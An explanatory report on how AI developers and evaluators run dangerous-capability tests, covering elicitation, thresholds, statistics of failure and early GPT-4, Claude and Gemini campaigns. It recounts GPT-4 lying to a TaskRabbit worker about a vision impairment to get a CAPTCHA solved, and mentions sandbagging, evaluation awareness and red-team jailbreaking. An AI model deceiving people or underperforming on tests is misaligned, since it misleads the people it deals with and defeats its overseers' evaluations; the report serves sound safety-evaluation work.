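# Lessons from running dangerous-capability evaluations on large multimodal models

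## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and how one is run

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold for severe harm at a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Developers run these tests before release, and often again afterwards, on frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Government institutes and independent evaluators run their own tests, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders often get limited access and little time.

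Most developers with a published safety policy watch for models that can hack or help with biological or chemical weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of twelve such policies. Nuclear weapons get less attention, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Many developers also test for autonomous action, such as evading human control or acquiring resources, and for the ability to do AI research, since a model that can might speed up the development of more capable ones.

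Manipulation has the least settled place on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework when it revised the framework in 2025, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. A year later, the company listed "harmful manipulation" among the four risks in the governance framework it wrote to meet new requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand.

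Developers tie the results to release decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which they promise stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for developers to explain away a bad result when a launch date is near, and it lets outsiders check whether they kept their promises. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files and the developer cannot recall them.

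### One campaign in order

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026 are a convenient example because the company published its conclusions at several points.

A campaign starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what steps, and where the AI model would help. "Dangerous" has no fixed meaning without one, so the testing framework in *FUSE* (2026) begins with one specific adversary. Zhang found that the developer Magic describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, while other companies write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and some describe no attacker at all. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. For Astra, OpenAI named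 two routes to severe harm: a malicious person using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions.

The threshold was Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it if it can, without human help, find and exploit flaws of all severity levels that are unknown to the software's maker, in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. Attacks on such flaws are called zero-day exploits. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI does not say there how many systems count as "many", which leaves room for judgement.

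Testers then choose tasks that bear on the threshold. OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a public benchmark on which a model must turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score means the benchmark is saturated, so it no longer separates strong models from each other. The model's training data may also have included the answers. Worried about this contamination, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The threshold concerns unknown flaws, which neither set tests, so experts also directed the model to attack a hardened browser and operating system.

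The next step, elicitation, affects results the most. Testers use prompting, tools, training and computation to bring out the model's full ability. A simple example is telling the model to work through a problem step by step before answering. Most hacking tests also need a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps, for instance by passing its commands to a terminal and returning the output. To keep refusals from masking ability, testers may use a helpful-only model, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran its test of autonomous influence campaigns on one when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may process and produce in one attempt, measured in word pieces called tokens. The attempt ends when the budget runs out, even if the model was close to succeeding.

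How much elicitation effort is enough depends on the attacker. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends matching elicitation to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, with some room for techniques invented after release. Falling short of this is called under-elicitation, and it leaves an elicitation gap between what the test measured and what the model could do with more or better elicitation. OpenAI reported Astra's benchmark results with the fuller access it planned to give defenders, because the ordinary product's restrictions would have lowered the scores.

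Testers then run the model on each task, usually several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. They run hacking tasks in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from real systems. Scoring can be automatic when success leaves a clear trace. On the newer V8 flaws, OpenAI counted how often Astra could run code of its own choosing and how many tokens it used. Other tests need expert graders or a human baseline, which is of little use unless readers know how much time, money and outside help the people had. Some evaluators convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

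A score doesn't explain why a model succeeded or failed, so testers read transcripts, the logs of what the model wrote and did. These may show that a tool crashed on every call or that the model misread its instructions. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating faults that are easy to fix from limits that some attackers might overcome, and both from genuine barriers. Transcripts matter for successes too. While working through the newer V8 set, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws, which the success rate alone would not have revealed.

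Developers usually publish the findings in a system card, a long report that accompanies a model's release. They can revise the card after release, as OpenAI (2026) did with Astra's, dating its changes and including a note that it had updated some alignment tests.

In many companies, the people who test a model are separate from those who decide whether to release it, which shields the testers from some of the pressure to ship. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model and was pausing internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay. By September 1, the expert-led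 work had produced a complete attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer, and OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. A small group of testers got the most advanced cyber functions first.

Developers can make other decisions on similar evidence. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is for a few trusted partners.

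### The kinds of test

Question sets are the easiest evaluations to run. Developers can run them within days and repeat them on every new model. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory problems, written by PhD-level virologists. A high score shows that a model has knowledge, but not whether a novice could act on its answers or whether the model could carry out a long project in which one mistake ruins many later steps.

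Agent tasks test what a model can do when given tools and a goal. The model works until it succeeds or its budget runs out. The classic form is the capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is a larger exercise in which the model attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated computer network. A captured flag is hard to dispute, but these exercises cover only part of what a real intrusion involves, and a capable model can fail because of a weak scaffold or a small budget.

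In expert red teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers act as attackers. They question the model freely, follow up on vague answers and try things that no question-writer thought of, so they can discover dangers as well as measure them. Their findings depend heavily on who they are and what resources they have, and a different team a month later may reach a different conclusion.

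None of these methods directly measures how much the model adds to what people can already do. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several frontier models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and those with few participants may miss a real effect. They can also overstate the threat, because the organisers give everyone a clear goal, and perhaps a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find alone.

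Testers cannot ask anyone to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, so they often rely on proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for a dangerous step. A proxy might be a laboratory procedure that requires the same skills but uses a harmless organism. Proxies can take the form of any of the other tests, and their value depends on how closely they match the real step. If the real step is necessary and the proxy is easier, failing the proxy is reassuring, but passing it proves little. OpenAI interprets its own pre-release proxies this way. Some can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a pass does not establish that it has. If experts have picked the wrong step, failure is not reassuring either, because a model that cannot invent a new biological threat might still help someone make an old one.

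### Successes and failures as evidence

If a model breaks into a test server, it has shown that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound on the model's capabilities. The bound holds only if the success is real. Contamination can produce a false success, and so can cheating, which means reaching a test's goal by a shortcut that the task forbids or that its designers never meant to allow.

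A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the ability, the elicitation may have been poor, or the task may be broken, for example because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. Some models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps after recognising that they are probably in a test (evaluation awareness).

Even a sound task can fail to reveal an ability by chance. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, testers who make ten independent runs have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes (0.95^10). A user who makes 100 tries has a more than 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100).

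Testers face the reverse problem, because they see the failures and must infer the rate. After ten failures and no successes, the highest rate they cannot exclude at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.05. That value is about 26%. Longer runs of failures tighten the limit slowly:

| Independent runs, all failures | Highest true success rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
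|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 59 | 5% | 99% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

A hundred tries help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise the one that worked. A hacker usually can, by checking whether the exploit runs. A novice with a hundred different laboratory protocols cannot tell which is right without doing the laboratory work, so retries help less in biology. An average score can also hide whether retries would help. A score of 5% on a whole test might mean that the model solves every task one time in twenty, or that it always solves the same one task in twenty and never the others, in which case retries gain nothing. The right number of tries also depends on the threat model. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflect the time and money a given attacker has.

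More runs make a result more precise, but they do not correct the error from a poor set-up. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several.

They argue more generally that tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance, and someone may later get more from it with extra training, a better scaffold or a new way of prompting. A model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might also pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. Testers cannot count on weaker, "precursor" abilities for early warning either, because these may appear at the same time as the dangerous ones. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor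 David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, testers need not find everything a model can do if they can reliably find more than any attacker will. Helpful-only models and special training give testers an advantage, but only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. Once the weights are public, testers lose most of that advantage. Barnett and Thiergart don't think the same reasoning works for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

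Developers largely accept that an evaluation can underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". But developers dispute, in effect, that a release decision needs a ceiling. The Frontier Model Forum describes three ways of arguing that a model is safe enough. A developer can show that the model is no more capable than one already judged acceptable, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) did in part by comparing Claude Opus 5 with the more capable Fable 5. It can show that the model fails at a step essential to an attack. Or it can simulate much of an attack and find that the model makes little difference.

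Each argument relies on an assumption in place of the missing upper bound: that the earlier model was assessed correctly, that the step is indispensable, or that the simulation resembles the real attack. These assumptions are safer to rely on when the model is far below the threshold. If a well-elicited model cannot manage even the easy prerequisites of an attack, it would still fall short after correcting for a large measurement error, so Barnett and Thiergart's objection has little practical force. Near the threshold, a small error is enough to change the conclusion. Models have moved steadily closer, and by 2026 several developers could no longer rule out that their models had crossed some thresholds.

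### What images, audio and screens add

A multimodal model can take in or produce images, audio, video or computer screens as well as text, so testers can set tasks closer to real work. LAB-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can read scientific figures. A model that can interpret a photograph of a failed experiment may help a novice who would not know how to describe what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a new kind of input that could help with laboratory work may warrant thorough assessment even when the model's general scores are below the frontier. Basic computer use might need no extra tests if it gives an attacker no help beyond what existing methods provide.

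Each new type of input also brings ways to fail that are unrelated to the dangerous capability being tested. Test software may shrink an image until its labels blur, or a model may identify the right button but click a few pixels away from it. These failures lower the score just as a lack of knowledge would. One check is to repeat the question with the image described in text. If the score rises, the image was the obstacle, and an attacker who can describe it could get around the problem in the same way.

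## The first campaigns, 2023 to early 2024: expert red teams and question sets

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training. More than 50 took part before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists their fields, which ranged from cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The experts probed the areas OpenAI guessed were riskiest, without a fixed test to run, and OpenAI then changed the model and tested again. The company admitted that its choice of experts affected what they looked for. They tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and a background in universities or industry, so risks already familiar to academics and AI companies probably got the most attention.

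OpenAI judged the risks mainly from an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safety training, which served much the same purpose as a helpful-only model does now. It had considered the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, but the experts found it too hard to use.

To test whether GPT-4 could help with weapons, the experts researched a set of questions using both the model and ordinary search engines. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people without scientific training. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because the people doing the research were experts. The experts also found that GPT-4's longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and that wrong answers often sounded persuasive. A novice might waste weeks on a wrong answer that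 an expert could quickly discard.

GPT-4 looked weak in cybersecurity. It could explain a flaw in a program short enough to fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), but it was poor at turning flaws into working attacks. One red teamer got further in chemistry by connecting the model to tools, including a literature search, a molecule database and a supplier's catalogue. Starting from a leukaemia drug, used as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous compound, the model found alternative compounds that were for sale.

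### The autonomy test of GPT-4

OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that wanted to know whether the model could replicate on its own, which would mean making money, renting servers and setting up new copies of itself. ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate tasks to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could make more money, copy itself and become more robust.

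The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding traces on the current server, and getting people to do small jobs through TaskRabbit, a site for hiring casual workers. In the best-known episode, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been instructed to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

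Early press reports treated this as a machine spontaneously hiring and deceiving a human. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites ARC's fuller account, in which people gave the model a great deal of help. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could fit a lie to a conversation, but not that it could have planned and carried out the whole task. It also doesn't show whether the model could have solved the puzzle itself, since OpenAI left GPT-4's image abilities out of its safety assessment.

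ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves. They made things up, and their more complex plans often went off course. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. It also did not have the final version, which had a longer context window and was better at some of the problem-solving that had limited earlier versions. OpenAI still wrote that the current model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself. The experiments support only the narrower claim that early versions failed in a simple loop without extra training. OpenAI conceded elsewhere in the report that a reliable judgement would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning.

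ARC's testing team later became the independent evaluator METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) made the testing more systematic by running four agents on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, but the team did not think this ruled out replication by near-future models. METR has since used larger sets of tasks and measured how much scores rise with better elicitation.

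### Anthropic's biology campaign

Anthropic chose a narrower subject and spent longer on it. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. The work started with a threat model: which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate the model's answers must be, and how often, to matter. On this view, one alarming paragraph proves little, because an attacker needs many correct pieces in a row. The experts used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and had to learn how to jailbreak the model, which means phrasing requests so that it answers despite being trained to refuse.

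The red team came from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy whose staff on the project had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, explains that the team wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a biological weapon and asked each at least ten times. The repeats mattered because the models often made mistakes but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

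Ten repeats are too few to measure a modest change in accuracy. To see whether models were improving, the team and the developers ran more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought the same study would probably have found low risk a year earlier. This is a reason to treat any such result as valid for only a few months.

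Anthropic reported that its models sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level, rarely in most of the areas studied but often in others. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing fast. The day before Anthropic published this, its chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that models could fill in some of the hard steps "incompletely and unreliably", and extrapolated that they might supply all the missing pieces within two to three years (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). The comparison with older models supports the direction of that forecast but is little evidence for its date.

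Anthropic kept the details secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders cannot check what it meant by "often" or what the experts counted as expert-level. Anthropic concluded that such work needs specialists with decades of experience and more than 100 hours with the model. It also concluded that developers should turn what the experts learn into repeatable automated tests, and that they need trusted partners to handle the results. Changes in training reduced harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect many pieces of expert-level information in one place.

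The company ended with a longer list of experiments to run than it started with. It most wanted to measure how much a model speeds up an attacker compared with a search engine, and to repeat this with models that use tools or take in images. Casagrande called the lack of a large comparison of this kind a major shortcoming. Uplift trials now make that comparison and are used alongside expert red teaming. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small early trials. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), experts graded each participant group's attack plan four to six times.

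### Where ordinary tests went wrong

By October 2023 Anthropic had tried most of the available ways to test a model, and the simple ones had been harder to use than it expected. Its *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) discusses them roughly in order of difficulty, starting with multiple-choice questions.

Its example was MMLU, a widely used set of questions in 57 subjects. Changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could move the score by about 5%. Laboratories also used different prompts, some questions had wrong answer keys, and models might have seen the questions in training.

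Later experiments show that some formatting changes affect a model's score much more than others, even though its knowledge stays the same. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 61.5% on MMLU with the original layout and 62.2% with numbers in place of letters. Reading the answer letter and the space before it as a single token raised the original score to 63.9%. Putting the answer choices before the question lowered the score to 44.5%.

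Questions about images have the same weakness. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave seven models five sets of image questions in 48 formats, changing only the labels and punctuation around the answers. They controlled for the order of the answers, which researchers already knew to matter. In the worst case, one model's accuracy changed by nearly 50 percentage points between two formats, moving it from second-last place to first. Part of the cause is that, in some formats, the software that cuts text into tokens joins a letter to its bracket, so the bare letter the model should answer with never appears as a token in the prompt. Newer models vary less, but GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% on one set.

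A four-point difference hardly matters if a model scores far below an expert, but it can determine which scores higher when the two are close. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a clumsy question format also makes a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can rephrase the question. Trying several formats is a form of elicitation that takes little effort.

Anthropic's next example shows that a correctly calculated score can still mislead. BBQ tests for social bias and gives scores from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. One of Anthropic's best engineers spent a full week getting it to run, and some models scored 0. The staff were pleased until a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they were not. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would look just as safe on a biology test, which is one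 reason testers now use helpful-only models and read the transcripts.

Public collections of tests offered developers a way to avoid this work. BIG-bench had 204 evaluations from more than 450 authors. Anthropic needed considerable engineering to install it, could not run it all in a reasonable time, found bugs in some of the tests and gave up. Stanford University ran the tests in another collection, HELM, itself, but it prompted every model in the same way, which handicaps any model trained to expect a different format. Claude expected a particular conversation format and sometimes answered oddly without it, so HELM gave a misleading picture of its performance. New results could also take months. For dangerous capabilities, developers have largely turned to tests built for a specific threat and adapted to each model.

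Anthropic also paid crowdworkers to talk with two models and choose the more helpful or less harmful one. This was closer to real use than an exam, but it was expensive, and the results depended on how creative and motivated the workers were. A model could also be rated less harmful because its answers were useless. Crowdworkers were unlikely to recognise a working step in making a weapon, so Anthropic turned to specialists for national-security risks. Some specialists needed security clearances, which could prevent them from telling the developer what they had found, and anyone who asked a model for controlled information might face legal trouble if it produced it. Anthropic called the practice "more art than science" because there was no standard way to do it.

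A model could write a new multiple-choice test in minutes, where people took days or months. But people still had to check the questions, and the tests could contain the model's biases and fabrications. Anthropic later combined model-written tests with expert red teaming. Its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes specialists who define a threat and probe for it by hand until they know which requests work. A language model then writes hundreds or thousands of variations, which become a repeatable test. This extends the experts' work, but the variations will probably omit any danger the experts overlooked at the start.

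Anthropic put outside audits last on its list, as the hardest. ARC had tested Anthropic's models as well as GPT-4. Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but it took full-time engineering support away from the company's own tests. ARC, like most auditors, kept its methods partly hidden so that the company could not prepare the model for them. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that if ARC had shared more detail, Anthropic could have helped it bring out more of the behaviour it was testing for. Secrecy protects a test from manipulation, but here it probably weakened the elicitation, since most people who know how to get the best performance from a model work for its developer. Such audits have since grown into longer arrangements. METR now reviews developers' risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal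 monitoring and security systems.

### Google DeepMind's lessons

Google used a more structured mix of questions and experts for its first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), specialists judged the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions on each of three risks: biological, radiological and nuclear. The chemistry test used more than 360 closed questions and no human raters. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to a catastrophe with biological, radiological, nuclear or chemical weapons. In hacking exercises, the stronger versions solved entry-level challenges but struggled with tasks that required longer exploration and planning.

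Fifty questions are few for such a broad conclusion. Even if specialists had found all 50 answers in one field harmless, up to about 6% of similar questions could still have produced a harmful answer, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/50)). That calculation also assumes that the 50 questions were a random sample of what an attacker might ask, which they were not.

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes what Google DeepMind learned from this work. Its most useful distinction is between development evaluations, which developers run repeatedly to improve a model, and assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. For assurance, a separate team uses prompts that the developers have never seen. If both use the same questions, the developers will end up tuning the model to them, and a better score may no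 longer mean a safer model. OpenAI applied a similar idea in 2026 when it built a fresh set of browser flaws for GPT-6 Astra.

Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing at several points in a model's development and use. During training, developers can still change the model easily but know little about how people will use it. After release, they know more about its use but find it harder to change. Weidinger and colleagues also advise piloting each new test, since most needed several revisions with specialists before they measured what their designers intended. Looking for rare failures takes so many runs that it can strain the computing systems. Before Gemini's release, the company's review council met to learn what the assurance tests measured so that it could interpret the results when they arrived.

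The paper also argues that much the same methods apply to familiar harms, such as bias, and to newer ones, such as help with biological weapons. This is true of many methods, including rater training, data security and checks for contamination, but less true of elicitation. A bias test should usually show how a model behaves with ordinary users, while a dangerous-capability evaluation should show the most that a determined person could get out of it. The paper gives almost no figures, so its lessons rest on first-hand experience rather than on measurements of how much each practice helped.

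### Why knowledge came first

In 2023 it was reasonable for developers to concentrate on testing models' knowledge, because models could explain a procedure far better than they could carry one out. GPT-4 had trouble following long plans, and Gemini did poorly on the longer hacking tasks. Developers could also quickly rerun question sets on each new version. They relied on experts because much of the dangerous material had no answer key, and few other people could tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake.

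Question sets also had a logical basis, which *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains. The knowledge they test is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be dangerous. As with other proxies, passing is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Google was still using such questions in 2025, along with open-ended ones that experts assessed, but developers now rely more on agent tasks and uplift trials for models that do well.

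The early campaigns did not test whether novices could follow a model's answers in a laboratory, and they only roughly measured how much those answers added to existing sources. Images received little attention, and Weidinger and colleagues noted that many existing safety evaluations covered only text. Before releasing Claude 3, which could process photographs and charts, Anthropic and outside red teamers tested how well it refused harmful requests that included pictures. These tests measured the model's safeguards but not its dangerous capabilities, because a model can reliably refuse requests that it is able to fulfill.

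The developers also did not report how much better their models would have done with more effort from the evaluators. Anthropic's experts had become better at questioning the model as they went along, ARC had worked without fine-tuning, and HELM had used the wrong format for Claude. Each of these suggested that the true ability was higher than the result, but nobody had estimated the difference.

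## Measuring how much testers miss, 2024: the elicitation gap

The evaluator METR published a rough measurement of the elicitation gap in March 2024. A year earlier, it had tested early versions of GPT-4 in a simple loop without fine-tuning, and could not say how much better the model might have done. For the new measurement, METR ran several versions of GPT-4 in increasingly elaborate scaffolds and compared the scores. It wanted to use the result to set safety margins. If extra work by the developer, or by someone who had stolen the model, could raise a score by a known amount, the developer could stop that far short of a dangerous level.

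The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups. The agents had to solve programming puzzles, repair faulty servers, build a small web service, keep a program running while another program tried to shut it down, and complete two very easy hacking exercises. Question answering and reasoning carried about 60% of the weight, and few of the tasks had much to do with severe harm. METR hoped that gains on ordinary tasks would roughly indicate gains on dangerous ones. It had not used any of the 195 tasks to develop its agents, so their scores could not come from practice on those tasks. Each agent could use 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution needed. Scores had levelled off by that point, although later models can make use of far more tokens.

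METR used four scaffolds, which roughly retraced its progress over the previous year. The simplest gave the model a short prompt and let it run system commands and Python code. The next switched to OpenAI's chat format and built-in tool calling. The third added tools for browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

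In the simplest scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version completed 30%. The difference came from OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. METR's best scaffold raised the score to 38%.

That last gain, from 30% to 38%, was not statistically significant. Each score had a margin of error of six points. If the scores were independent, the difference would have a margin of about 8.5 points (√(6² + 6²)), so the true gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 16 points.

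METR warned, based on these numbers, that testers who use a model before it has learned to follow instructions and use tools may miss most of what it can do. Post-training mattered about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR also found it tentatively reassuring that its own serious effort had gained little, since this suggests that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, other people may struggle to get dramatically more out of it.

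The reassuring finding is weaker evidence than the warning, because it rests on one team's failure to find something. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered one kind of training and no access to the weights. Someone who stole the weights would not have had these limits. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. OpenAI had probably done more to improve GPT-4 on ordinary tasks than on dangerous ones, where easy gains might remain. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

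Other features of the experiment probably made the differences look too large. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may reflect the prompts more than the model. It also chose tasks on which it expected these agents to perform differently, and for some groups of tasks it first checked that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one.

METR also tried two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, with the same model. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold.

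### METR's procedure

Nobody can try every way of improving a model before each release. In the guidelines that accompanied the experiment, METR (2024) therefore asked testers to make a moderate effort and then treat the remaining failures according to how easily someone could fix them. The score should reflect what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work. This also makes it harder for a developer to pass by training its model to fail the test tasks.

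Testers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and put it in the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands, see the output and keep track of tasks that are too long for its context window. METR expected developers to have better scaffolds than its own, including ones that made better use of images. If a new model follows instructions less reliably than its predecessor, testers have more work to do before its scores are a useful measure of its capabilities.

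Testers then improve the agent using a development set, a group of tasks reserved for this purpose. After each round they read the transcripts and sort the failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and a simple fix would work on almost any task. For example, the model might refuse, describe the work instead of doing it, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left, or a bug might have cut off half of the instructions. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Some failures fall in between because a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. An agent that checks every step, for instance, makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens.

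Practice ends when the testers have dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after dealing with the five most important.

Next, the testers score the model on held-out tasks, which they have not used for practice. They still correct spurious failures. They can fix the problem and either rerun the task or let the model continue, or they can count the attempt as a success. They do not correct real failures. They can correct in-between failures here too, or accept those that remain after practice.

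The result depends heavily on how testers sort failures into spurious and real. METR's rule of thumb is that a spurious failure should recur in the same direction, and that an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should be able to notice and correct it. For example, always assuming a task is easier than it is counts as spurious, while guessing too high on some tasks and too low on others counts as real. METR lists misclassification as a weakness, since testers will underestimate the model if they treat a fixable failure as real and overestimate it if they excuse a real one.

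METR added several checks on this judgement. A third party can read the transcripts and confirm that the testers followed the rules in handling each failure. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, and another team can later try to prove them wrong. The testers can also run the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4 to see whether the score is reasonable. But METR had not yet used this method for a full evaluation, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

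*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. It accepts adherence to the guidelines as indirect evidence of adequate elicitation, and also asks for documentation and an independent review of the transcripts. These are better evidence, because following an untested procedure correctly does not show that it works. The template also counts fine-tuning in the developer's favour, partly because fine-tuning may expose a model that is hiding its ability, but warns that better training examples might have produced a better score.

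### The safety margin

Even careful testers will leave some gap, so METR's last step is to add a margin. How large a given gap is depends on the scale. METR's wider protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a skilled person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. The lowest covers tasks of one to four minutes, and the highest covers tasks of 64 to 256 hours. Testers add up the average success rates at all the levels to get a number, L, and convert it to an early form of time horizon:

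horizon in hours = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's illustrations, an agent succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the top two. L is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation added ten percentage points at each of the top five levels, L would rise to 3.84 and the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. A gap that looks modest in percentage points can therefore be large in task length.

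Testers raise the measured score to allow for later gains in capability, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer about to publish a model's weights has to allow for all the fine-tuning others might do, while one planning to train a larger version has to allow for the extra scale.

METR did not think it could defend a full set of thresholds. As a very conservative starting point, it suggested that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer scaled it up another fourfold. Its experiment with GPT-4 gave a rough guide to the adjustment, but testers could not apply the result directly because the experiment used different tasks and measured the share of tasks completed rather than a time horizon.

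### Larger gaps: Project Naptime and o1-preview

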